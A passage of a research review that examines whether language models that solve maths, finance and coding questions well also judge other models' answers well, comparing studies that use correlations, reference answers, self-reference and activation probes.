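Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested three judges on CodeJudgeBench's pairs: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and an unspecified GPT model. Without changing the programs, they added a short note to the prompt, such as one saying that the first answer had a confident tone and the second a hesitant one. The note always described the first answer the same way, whether or not it was correct. These are the code generation results for two of the eleven notes, with averages calculated from the other columns.

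| Judge and note about the first answer | Right answer first | Right answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "confident" | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, "highly detailed" | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, "confident" | 76.4 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, "highly detailed" | 57.6 | 80.2 | 68.9 |

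Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is close to guessing, and its choice when there is a note depends mostly on which answer the note favours. Qwen3-4B shifts less. The averages hardly change because the note favours the right answer half of the time, but the bias may not average out in practice. If one model's programs always come with confident comments, the same bias affects every comparison involving that model, and swapping the order of the answers won't remove it.

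The GPT judge was stronger, but a note could still lower its accuracy. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested it only with the right answer first, and its accuracy on test generation fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note mentioned rich formatting and trivia. When given the same pair twice with no note, it repeated its verdict only 85% of the time on code generation and 70% on test generation.

Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of pairs, against 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. On many of the others, it kept writing until it reached the length limit or started solving the problem, much like the maths models that failed on MR-GSM8K. Its accuracy counts only the pairs it answered. On code generation, that accuracy was 71.5%, but it would fall to about 60% if each missing verdict counted as a coin toss (own arithmetic).

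### Why the link looked stronger on MBPP+

The highest of Chen and colleagues' three correlations was 0.899, on MBPP+. The studies here don't directly contradict it. They mostly show that judges of code make many mistakes, and models can rank in the same order at judging as at coding even if they all judge poorly. But these studies offer much less support for a link that strong, probably for two reasons.

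Probably more important, one of the two programs in every MBPP+ comparison was the judge's own, which gave good coders an advantage that CodeJudgeBench removes. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when a model judged test cases it had generated itself, most of its errors were accepting wrong cases, which is a related reason for caution about judges that check their own work.

A correlation is also harder to detect on hard problems, where judges' scores vary less. Chen and colleagues' judges scored between 49% and 77% on the short MBPP+ problems. On CodeJudgeBench, the nine judges that don't reason at length scored within about six points of each other and not far above chance. Some of them may be much better at coding than others, but the difference would barely show in their judging accuracy.

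Reasoning probably has the opposite effect. It helps models both write and judge code, so a correlation across all 26 CodeJudgeBench judges might well be strong. But much of it would come from the difference between models that reason and models that don't, so it would be little help in choosing between two models that both reason. Chen and colleagues' judges all answered with a single letter, so that difference can't explain their correlation. Repeating their experiment with the same eleven judges and the same short problems, but with both programs written by other models, would show how much of the 0.899 correlation depends on the judge's own answer.

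## Question-by-question studies within a single judge

The correlations reported so far compare models with each other. Two studies instead compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had solved with its verdicts on questions it had not, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging is largely independent of solving. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) conclude that judges without a correct reference answer agree well with human experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves.

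### Eleven judges and three weaker answering models

Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, four Gemini Flash models, three Gemma 3 models and three Mistral models as judges. The answers came from three other models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, so no judge graded its own work.

The 21 tasks are the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, GSM8K and two of its variants, and four sets of chatbot conversations. Each task has 100 questions with three answers each, so every judge gave 4,200 verdicts on MMLU-Pro alone. Each judge was prompted to solve the question step by step, compare its result with the answer, and then label the answer correct or incorrect. A judge counts as having solved a question if it did so in a separate attempt, without seeing anyone else's answer.

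MMLU-Pro is a better test than the conversation sets, which have no correct answers. In the conversation sets, "solving" means picking the reply that people preferred, and "judging" means agreeing or disagreeing with another model's pick. A judge whose tastes consistently differ from people's will get the same conversations wrong in both tasks, so the two scores will be linked even if knowledge plays no part.

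Across the eleven models, better solvers were also better judges on MMLU-Pro, the maths sets and creative writing. The trend was less clear on the other three conversation sets. Lin and colleagues then looked at each judge separately to find out whether the trend came from knowing the answers or from general strength. The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro. The partial correlation is between solving and judging, holding fixed whether the judged answer was correct. The last column is the share of answers the judge accepted minus the share that were right, in percentage points.

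| Judge | F1, solved questions | F1, failed questions | Partial correlation | Lean towards "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 32.7 | 0.28 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 35.3 | 0.29 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 89.3 | 36.8 | 0.26 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.6 | 38.1 | 0.27 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 88.4 | 43.8 | 0.19 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.4 | 43.6 | 0.24 | 16.3 |
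| Gemma 3 12B | 88.4 | 46.8 | 0.19 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4 | 54.9 | 0.13 | 17.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 88.9 | 38.2 | 0.27 | 21.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89.0 | 35.3 | 0.24 | 22.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 88.5 | 39.2 | 0.22 | 16.9 |

Every judge has a much higher F1 score on questions it solved than on questions it didn't. The partial correlations look weak by comparison. Across MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and creative writing, 25 of the 33 correlations are below 0.3 and none is above 0.5. On the other five datasets, 45 of the 54 that can be calculated are below 0.3, and the highest is 0.44.

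### The lean towards "correct"

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the confound that the partial correlation is meant to remove. Their judges accept too many answers, and the answers to questions a judge solved are right more often. The judge can therefore score much better on those questions without using what it knows.

In 86 of the 88 pairings of eleven judges with eight data sets, the judge accepted more answers than were right. The size of this lean is the number of wrong answers accepted minus the number of right answers rejected, as a percentage of all answers. It ranged from 1 to 7 points on GSM8K and from 23 to 36 on creative writing. GSM8K had few wrong answers to accept, so its smaller lean doesn't mean the judges were stricter there.

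A weaker model can also look like the better judge because it accepts more answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on correct answers to MMLU-Pro questions that the judge itself had failed. Every answer in that set was correct, so a judge scored by accepting it, and Flash Lite accepts more answers than Flash.

Judges don't always err toward accepting answers. Gemma 3 4B accepted slightly too few answers on one GSM8K variant, and GPT-4-Turbo rejected about 30% of the right solutions in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a Claude Opus judge without an answer key wrongly rejected 30.7% of the correct answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. It rejected them because they were statistics drawn from many papers, which it had no way to check. So a judge that can't verify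 an answer may also wrongly reject it.

### When the judge was right and the answering model wrong

To separate knowledge from leniency, Lin and colleagues divided the verdicts into four groups, by whether the judge had solved the question and whether the answer was right. Most judges usually accepted right answers, even to questions they had failed. The group that matters most is wrong answers to questions the judge had solved, because a judge that used its knowledge would reject nearly all of them.

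On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% in this group. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the two judges with the smallest lean, did clearly better. On creative writing, the best score was 44%.

It is unclear what the 60% measures. Lin and colleagues call it F1, but their formula would give every judge an F1 of zero in a group with no right answers. If it is the share of wrong answers rejected, the two judges accepted 40% of them. If it is an F1 calculated for the verdict "incorrect", they accepted 57% (own arithmetic). Either way, two strong models accepted around half of the wrong answers to questions they could solve.

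This is surprising because the prompt told the judges to solve the question first. Some of their original correct answers may have been lucky, since a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time, and a judge may make a new mistake on its second attempt. The wrong answer being judged may also have misled the judge as it worked through the question, as happened to GPT-4 on Zheng and colleagues' maths questions. Lin and colleagues favour an explanation like this last one, attributing the weak correlation mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the answers they are judging.

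### Is judging independent of solving?

"Largely independent" is too strong for MMLU-Pro. All eleven partial correlations are positive, and with 1,400 questions even the lowest, 0.13 for Gemma 3 4B, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.18 (own arithmetic). The correlation also rises with size among the Gemma models, from 0.13 to 0.19 to 0.24, and is higher for Gemini 1.5 Flash than for the smaller 8B version. Stronger judges' verdicts seem to depend more on whether the judge can solve the question.

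Lin and colleagues show the four groups only in a coloured chart, so the following example uses an invented judge, with results close to Llama 3.1 405B's, to show how large an effect 0.28 is. The judge grades 1,000 answers and can solve 70% of the questions.

| | Solved questions | Failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 455 of 480 (95%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 132 of 220 (60%) | 80 of 240 (33%) |
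| F1 | 89% | 32% |

This hypothetical judge has a partial correlation of 0.27 and a lean of 20.5 points. It catches 60% of the errors on questions it can solve and 33% on the others, so a correlation most people would call weak can accompany a large practical difference. These numbers are not estimates of what Llama did, because other breakdowns would fit its published figures about as well.

The F1 gap, however, exaggerates the link. Suppose the same judge accepted right answers at its overall rate of 92% and wrong ones at its overall rate of 54%, whether or not it could solve the question. Its F1 would still be 85% on solved questions and 45% on failed ones. So about 40 of the 57 points between its actual F1 scores would remain even if solving the question made no difference to its judging (own arithmetic).

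The partial correlation would be well below 1 even for a judge whose verdicts depended entirely on its own answers. Suppose a judge answers every question itself and accepts another answer only if it matches its own. When its own answer is wrong, it rejects every right answer, but it also correctly rejects every wrong answer that differs from its own. If a third of the wrong answers to those questions matched its own, its partial correlation on the same 1,000 answers would be about 0.65. The observed 0.28 is a moderate link by comparison.

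The ceiling on correlations between yes/no variables probably matters little on MMLU-Pro. The hypothetical judge solves 70% of the questions and gets 71% of its verdicts right, and because those rates are so close, the ceiling is almost 1. The ceiling may matter more on GSM8K, where the judges solved nearly all the questions.

GSM8K has too few failed questions to support firm conclusions. F1 on them is 0% for Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash but 91% for Mistral Large 2, which a judge would score by accepting five right answers and making one mistake. Six of the eleven partial correlations on GSM8K are too small to distinguish from zero with 100 questions (own arithmetic), and four of the other five are above 0.3. On the variant where Mistral Medium 3 failed no questions, Lin and colleagues still report an F1 of 0 for its failed questions and a gap of 95.5 points.

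### Finance questions graded by experts

Krumdick and colleagues wanted to test judges on questions that require professional knowledge. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations, and spent about an hour on each question and its reference answer. One question asks for the 2023 expense of a two-year phone lease that began on 1 April that year, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. An answer of $3,000, the first payment, would look plausible but be wrong.

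The study added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench. Their GPT-4 reference answers needed correcting first, because 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human labels: correct, incorrect or not sure. Annotators had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of cases where annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. In the released *No Free Labels* data, one GPT-4o answer from a conversation about pension plans has one "correct" and two "not sure" labels. So even specialists with a reference answer could not always settle whether an answer was right, a difficulty that doesn't show up in a multiple-choice benchmark.

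Five of the six models then served as judges. The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, did not, because it too often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The judges could reason before each verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five attempts. The pairwise test presented discordant pairs in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. This table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge had no reference answer.

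| Judge | Pairwise, solved | Pairwise, failed | Pointwise, solved | Pointwise, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Every judge agrees less with the experts on questions it failed than on questions it solved. Phi-4's pairwise verdicts on the questions it failed are no better than chance. The drop is small for Yi, the weakest judge on solved questions, and Yi's drop in pointwise judging is within the margin of error. This fits the pattern in the Gemma family, where the weakest judge's verdicts depended least on whether it could solve the question.

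Krumdick and colleagues describe agreement as high on questions the judge could answer. That is fair for four of the judges in pairwise judging, but in pointwise judging, agreement on those questions is only between 0.23 and 0.61.

The pointwise columns have the same weakness as F1, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are right. The invented judge, which accepts 92% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones whether or not it solved the question, would have a kappa of 0.42 on solved questions and 0.21 on failed ones (own arithmetic). Part of each pointwise drop may therefore come from a difference in the share of right answers.

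The pairwise results don't have that problem, because every pair contains exactly one right answer. Neither a tendency to say "correct" nor a change in the share of right answers can produce the drop. This makes GPT-4o's fall from 0.78 to 0.30 better evidence that solving the question matters than any of the pointwise results.

However, the judges also judged their own answers, which Lin and colleagues avoided. When a discordant pair includes the judge's own answer, that answer is always the right one if the judge solved the question and the wrong one if it failed. Any self-preference therefore raises agreement on solved questions and lowers it on failed ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that models wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, so self-preference probably explains some of the pairwise drop.

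A judge can also accept another model's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance exam questions and calculations, reworded in up to ten ways. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap arises because hard questions are hard for both models. But on some questions, both gave the same wrong answer in every rewording. A judge that shares an answering model's mistake will accept it even if the judge follows its instructions and solves the question first.

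### Why similar results sound so different

The invented judge's kappa is 0.59 on questions it solved and 0.02 on questions it failed, which is about what Krumdick and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 in pointwise judging. Its partial correlation is 0.27, which Lin and colleagues would call weak. Both groups' conclusions can therefore describe the same verdicts, and most of their disagreement is about which summary statistic to use.

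A partial correlation measures how well a judge's success at solving a question predicts whether its verdict on that question is right. The prediction is poor because judges give many wrong verdicts on questions they can solve and many right ones on questions they can't, for instance by accepting a correct answer they could not have produced. This supports Lin and colleagues' warning against picking a judge by its benchmark scores.

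Kappa, calculated separately for each group, measures how informative the verdicts in that group are. On failed questions, the invented judge accepts 70% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts carry almost no information, even though about 41% of them are correct. When a judge has no reference answer, its failure on a question is a strong reason to distrust its verdict there, but solving the question is only a mild reason to trust it. People using the judge often won't know which questions it has failed.

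Comparing solved with failed questions can't show by itself that knowing the answer improves a judge's verdict, because the failed questions are also harder. A wrong answer to a hard question may be more difficult to spot even for a judge that knows the right one. Comparing two judges on the same wrong answer, when only one solved the question, would hold difficulty fixed, but that one is likely to be the stronger judge anyway. A cleaner test keeps the judge and the question the same and changes only whether the judge has the answer. Krumdick and colleagues also ran this test, and agreement on failed questions rose sharply when they gave the judges correct answers written by experts.

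## Experiments that change what the judge knows or how it reasons

Researchers can change what the judge knows or how it reaches a verdict, for example by giving it an expert's answer, and then test whether its verdicts improve.

### An expert's answer as reference

Krumdick and colleagues had their five judges assess the same answers several times, each time with different help:

- no reference
- the judge's own answer to the question
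- the expert's answer
- a "wrong" reference, which is the expert's answer edited by hand so that it keeps its style but reaches a false result
- a "random" reference, which is the expert's answer to some other question.

Whenever the prompt included a reference, it described the reference as always correct and instructed the judge to start by comparing the answer with it.

On questions the judge had solved, seeing the expert's answer generally made no significant difference. On questions it had failed, the kind of reference mattered a great deal, especially for the stronger judges, and the expert's answer brought their judgments much closer to those of the human graders. Using the judge's own answer as the reference could reduce agreement. When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers to questions it had failed, its kappa with the human graders was 0.30 with no reference and 0.14 with its own answer,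 which was wrong by definition.

With the "wrong" references, judges rejected a large share of the right answers. Random references didn't have this effect, so the false content caused the rejections, not just the extra text in the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues also tried GPT-4o's answers as references, keeping only those that the human graders had marked correct. The gap between human-written and model-written references shrank in this test, so an expert's reference seems to be useful mostly because it is correct.

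A good reference answer can outweigh a large difference in solving ability. Qwen2.5-7B solved 50.5% of the 200 questions and GPT-4o solved 69.5% (own arithmetic), but Qwen with the expert's answers could judge the same responses better than GPT-4o could without them.

The study probably makes the expert references look a little more helpful than they are. The human graders used the same references and had instructions to treat them as correct even when they found a mistake. A judge with the same reference would therefore agree with the graders even where both were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had each reference checked at least twice, so there shouldn't be many such cases.

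Even with a reference, judging takes more than simple matching. Krumdick and colleagues tested programs that picked whichever answer was most similar to the expert's, in wording or in meaning as an embedding model measures it. All of them did worse than the worst language-model judge.

Knowing the subject can also help a judge catch errors in a reference. One edited reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an IRA, a type of American retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the errors and accepted Phi-4's correct answer, although the prompt described the reference as always right. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. So there is still some reason to prefer a judge that knows the subject when references are unreliable.

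### The judge's own answer as reference

Experts are expensive, so Lin and colleagues tested whether a judge's own answer could replace an expert's as the reference. The judge first answers the question without seeing any other answers. It then receives this answer as a reference, along with the answer it has to assess. The prompt doesn't identify who wrote the reference, and still asks the judge to solve the question again and compare all the answers.

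The ordinary prompt also told the judge to solve the question first. Self-reference adds only a solution that the judge wrote before the other model's answer could influence it, so the judge gains no outside knowledge.

This table gives the average partial correlation between solving and judging over the eleven judges (own arithmetic).

| Dataset | Ordinary judging | With own answer as reference | Increase |
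|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| MT-bench writing | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Self-reference raises the correlations by about 0.35 on average. With it, 22 of the 33 correlations are above 0.5, while none was before. Lin and colleagues conclude that task accuracy reliably predicts judging ability when judges use self-reference.

Part of that increase is built into the method. Take a judge that ignores everything except whether an answer matches its own:

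| Judge's own answer | Answer judged | Verdict, many possible answers | Verdict, two possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepts, correctly | Accepts, correctly |
| Right | Wrong | Rejects, correctly | Rejects, correctly |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects, wrongly | Rejects, wrongly |
| Wrong | Wrong | Usually rejects, correctly | Accepts, wrongly |

In the last column, the verdict is right exactly when the judge solved the question, so the correlation is 1 regardless of the judge's ability. MT-bench writing is close to this case, because "solving" there means picking which of two replies people preferred. This is probably why it shows by far the largest increase, with one judge reaching 0.93. Without MT-bench writing, the average increase is 0.28 by my calculation.

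MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a different wrong answer. This keeps the correlation below 1. It was about 0.65 for the previous section's hypothetical judge, which accepted only answers that matched its own. The real judges now range from 0.41 to 0.59, so their verdicts seem to follow their own answers, including the wrong ones, much more closely than before.

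A higher correlation doesn't mean better judging. On MMLU-Pro, self-reference gave higher F1 scores than ordinary judging only for judges that solved more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ between datasets. An invented example shows why a threshold exists (own arithmetic). It uses the previous section's 1,000 answers, 540 of them right, and assumes that a third of the wrong answers to questions a judge failed match that judge's own answers. The weaker judge solved the questions behind 320 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones.

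| | Ordinary judging | Follows own answers, solves 70% | Follows own answers, solves 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 540 | 497 | 480 | 320 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 460 | 212 | 380 | 333 |
| Judging accuracy | 70.9% | 86.0% | 65.3% |
| F1 | 77% | 87% | 65% |

Both judges catch many more errors when they follow their own answers, because they stop accepting answers that conflict with theirs. The strong solver rejects only 17 more correct answers as a result, but the weak solver rejects 177 more, which outweighs the benefit of the extra errors it catches.

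Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call error propagation, and recommend the method only for judges that are good at the task. The method may be riskier than their results suggest, because their answering models were generally weaker than the judges. When the answering model is stronger than the judge, more of its right answers will be to questions the judge got wrong, and a judge that follows its own answer will reject all of those answers. GPT-4o's fall from 0.30 to 0.14 shows the same harm. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges given their own answers as references favoured their own work more than judges given no reference.

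If judges ordinarily relied on what they could work out alone, giving them their own earlier answer would have changed little. The large change suggests that seeing another model's answer often leads a judge away from a solution it would have reached by itself, which supports Lin and colleagues' explanation for the weak correlations.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues varied how much a judge writes before it decides. In three settings, they measured the harmful rate, which is the share of cases in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one. In the first setting, the judge replies with a single letter. In the second, the same model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. In the third, the judge is a DeepSeek R1-Distill model of the same family and size, which reasons at length by default.

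Each cell gives the harmful rate in percent for a single letter, written reasoning and the long-reasoning model, in that order.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 / 22.8 / 15.3 | 48.1 / 41.2 / 40.2 | 65.4 / 21.1 / 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 / 21.2 / 17.6 | 73.4 / 68.5 / 61.9 | 44.1 / 34.8 / 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 / 19.3 / 17.0 | 63.6 / 40.4 / 33.1 | 47.7 / 32.7 / 15.7 |
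| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 / 27.0 / 24.0 | 68.4 / 63.3 / 53.1 | 53.6 / 41.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 / 56.2 / 34.6 | 76.0 / 57.1 / 55.9 | 50.2 / 30.1 / 5.4 |

The rate falls at every step in all fifteen cells. Comparing single-letter verdicts with written reasoning is cleaner, since the same model judges the same pairs of answers. Averaged over the five judges, written reasoning lowers the rate by 42% on MATH500 and 39% on MBPP+, but only 18% on MMLU (own arithmetic). We would expect this pattern if reasoning helps a judge work out the right answer, because a model can redo a calculation but can't derive a fact it never learned. Reasoning may also just make the judge read the other answer more carefully.

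Individual cells are much less certain than the overall pattern. Qwen2.5-32B's fall from 71.0% to 56.2% on MATH500 is based on only a handful of cases for several opponents. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, its rate rose from 80% to 100%, which could be a change of one question out of five. Against GPT-4o, it fell from 33.3% to 11.1%, which could be a drop from three questions out of nine to one.

The figures for the long-reasoning models are harder to interpret because these models also wrote their own answers. Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning model failed different questions, so their figures of 56.2% and 34.6% come from different pairs. The difference could come from better judging or from mistakes that were easier to recognise.

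There is some sign of the latter on code. The reasoning model's harmful rate against GPT-4o on MBPP+ is 1.6%, which requires at least 61 cases where only GPT-4o was right. Qwen2.5-32B's two rates against GPT-4o on the same benchmark, 28.0% and 8.0%, fit just 25 such cases (own arithmetic). So the reasoning model seems to have failed more of the problems GPT-4o solved than Qwen2.5-32B did. If many of those failures were, say, badly formatted or unfinished programs, even a mediocre judge would reject them.

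A judge could also lower its harmful rate by doubting its own answers or calling more ties, without getting better at telling right from wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report overall judging accuracy for the judges that reasoned. JudgeBench provides some of the missing evidence, because o3-mini gained about 10 points there with more reasoning while judging answers it hadn't written.

Reasoning also makes a judge generate more text. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B wrote an average of 126 tokens (words or parts of words) before its verdict, and the long-reasoning model wrote 796. The extra text may not be worth generating when the judge already has a reference. Laddha and colleagues' judges all had one, and reasoning made some of these judges slightly less accurate.

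### Reading a small model's activations

A model may contain information about an answer's quality that is missing from its written verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this information in the activations of small models, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They call the approach "Representation-as-a-Judge".

It works in four steps:

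1. Llama-3-8B writes solutions to questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scores each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects: logic, factual accuracy, consistency with the question, whether it includes the essential steps, and fluency.
3. A small model reads the same scoring prompt. Instead of asking for its score, the researchers record its activations at every layer, usually averaging them over all the words.
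4. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from those numbers. The small model itself doesn't change.

The small models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. They judged poorly when Li and colleagues asked them for scores in the usual way. On the logic of MATH solutions, Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 of 18.2% and Qwen3-1.7B had 15.1%. Guessing would give about 20%, because the researchers had balanced the data so that all five scores were equally common.

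On most tasks, the probes raised F1 by more than 20 points. They reached roughly 50–60% at predicting the exact score, and 80–90% at telling good solutions (scored 4 or 5) from the rest. Labelling everything as not good would give about 45% on that easier task (own arithmetic). The probes typically needed fewer than 100 examples of each score. They also did better than a Qwen3-0.6B model fine-tuned on the same examples, so having examples to learn from doesn't fully explain their advantage.

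Li and colleagues then used the probes on Qwen3-1.7B to choose training data for another model, Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B learned roughly as well from the solutions the probes ranked highest as from those DeepSeek-V3 ranked highest, and better than from a random selection.

They take all this as support for their Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis, that judging an answer requires much less capacity than writing one. The hypothesis would help explain why weak solvers can appear to be very poor judges. These models may hold usable information about quality but fail to turn it into a score.

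The evidence for that is limited, because the probes learn to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings, not whether the solutions are correct. If DeepSeek-V3 rates a convincing wrong solution highly, a probe that does the same counts as accurate. Some of the aspects also have little to do with correctness. One of the highest scores, 96.3% for a probe on Llama-3.2-1B, was for judging fluency.

A probe might also succeed without assessing the solution. One model wrote all the solutions, and it presumably did better on easy questions, so a probe could predict a high score just by detecting an easy question. Training a probe on the question alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from this. Testing the probes on discordant pairs would be better, since both answers in a pair are to the same question.

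Bigger models didn't consistently make better evaluators in this experiment, with or without probes. For example, the fluency probe on Llama-3.2-1B beat the one on Llama-3.1-8B by almost 4 points. The two Qwen3 scores for logic are poor evidence of this pattern, since neither model beats guessing. If further studies find the same pattern for correctness, part of the correlation between solving and judging would come from how well models express what they have already worked out.

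### How far access to the right answer explains good judging

If stronger solvers judge better only because they know the answer more often, their advantage should disappear once every judge is given the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues gave reference answers to a small model and a very large one, and found that the advantage almost disappeared on maths. A reference answer is less conclusive when many different answers can be right, as with code.

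Much of the bad judging on questions a judge has failed therefore seems to come from not having the answer. That can't explain the errors on questions the judge has solved. Krumdick and colleagues' judges often disagreed with the experts about single answers to those questions too, and giving them the expert's answer generally didn't help much. The experts failed an answer for any wrong step, so some of these errors may come from judges missing flaws in the working when the final result matches theirs. The self-reference experiment also suggests that judges don't always use the answer they have.

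None of these experiments changed how well a judge can solve problems. A reference gives the judge an answer but not the ability to work it out, and that ability might also help it follow an unfamiliar argument or find the step where the argument fails. Researchers could test this by training a copy of a judge to solve one type of problem, then comparing its verdicts with the original's on new problems of that type, giving both the same references.

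## Analyses of the mistakes that judges make

Two judges can both be right about 80% of answers and still deserve different amounts of trust. One judge's mistakes may be random, so that they affect every answering model about equally, while the other mostly errs in favour of polished answers or of models that resemble it. Collecting more verdicts won't average out the second judge's mistakes.

### Answers that look right

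In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families solve maths problems and judge pairs of solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, the two hardest levels of MATH, and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT. Each judge reasoned in writing, then gave one of four verdicts: both answers right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right.

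On discordant pairs, judging accuracy correlates with the judges' own task accuracy at 0.87 on GSM8K, 0.86 on AQUA-RAT and 0.73 on MATH (my calculation). Much of this correlation comes from Gemma 2 2B, by far the weakest solver, whose verdicts are about as accurate as picking one of the four possible verdicts at random. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.57, 0.56 and 0.48, and with seven models none of them is statistically distinguishable from zero. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 21% of the problems and Qwen2.5-7B solved 60%, yet Llama was the slightly better judge (61% against 58%).

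Stephan and colleagues then found that the gap in task accuracy between the two answering models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy on these pairs. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B as judge.

| Right answer by | Wrong answer by | Benchmark | Gap in task accuracy | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | +57 points | 94.6% of 1,655 |
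| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | AQUA-RAT | +8 | 62.5% of 64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B, second attempt | MATH | 0 | 49.5% of 206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | AQUA-RAT | −7 | 42.3% of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | −56 | 15.0% of 20 |

Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favour stronger models even when those models are wrong, although the judges didn't know who had written the answers. This may be because stronger models write more convincing answers. The tendency reduces the judges' accuracy only slightly overall, since the stronger model is usually the one that is right.

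Style may not be the cause, though. The questions that Gemma 2 2B solves and Qwen2.5-14B fails are unusual: they may contain a trap that misleads most strong models, including the judge, or Gemma may have reached the right number through faulty working. A judge that solved every question itself and ignored style would produce much the same table, because its own answers would usually agree with the stronger model's. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which swaps in another model's wrong answer to the same question, would help separate the two explanations.

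Stephan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of the four largest judges, using only the words in the two answers or their sequences of parts of speech. The classifiers predicted between 69% and 76% of the verdicts, which Stephan and colleagues take as a sign that the judges largely ignore the reasoning. But these judges called both answers right in 50–55% of cases, so a classifier that always predicted this verdict would be right that often. The words also indicate which benchmark a question comes from, and two right answers are far more common on GSM8K than on MATH. A perfect judge's verdicts might be just as predictable, which researchers could check by training the same classifiers on the correct verdicts.

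When a good solver judged the answers of two other models, adopting whichever answer it preferred improved on the better of the two models by an average of only 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 0.9 with Qwen2.5-14B. Having the judge solve the question too, and taking the majority of the three answers, did at least as well on average.

These judges date from 2024, and none reasons at length by default. Later results suggest that appearances mislead reasoning models less. On JudgeBench, the same model wrote both answers, so a judge can't infer which is better from the writer's general strength. o3-mini scored 81% there, far above Llama 3.1 70B's 49.5% in the similar row above, although Llama judged answers to different questions and had four verdicts to choose from. In Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard's test on code, the "confident" note also swayed Qwen3-4B, which comes from a family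 that reasons at length, much less than it swayed Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

### Giving the same wrong answer

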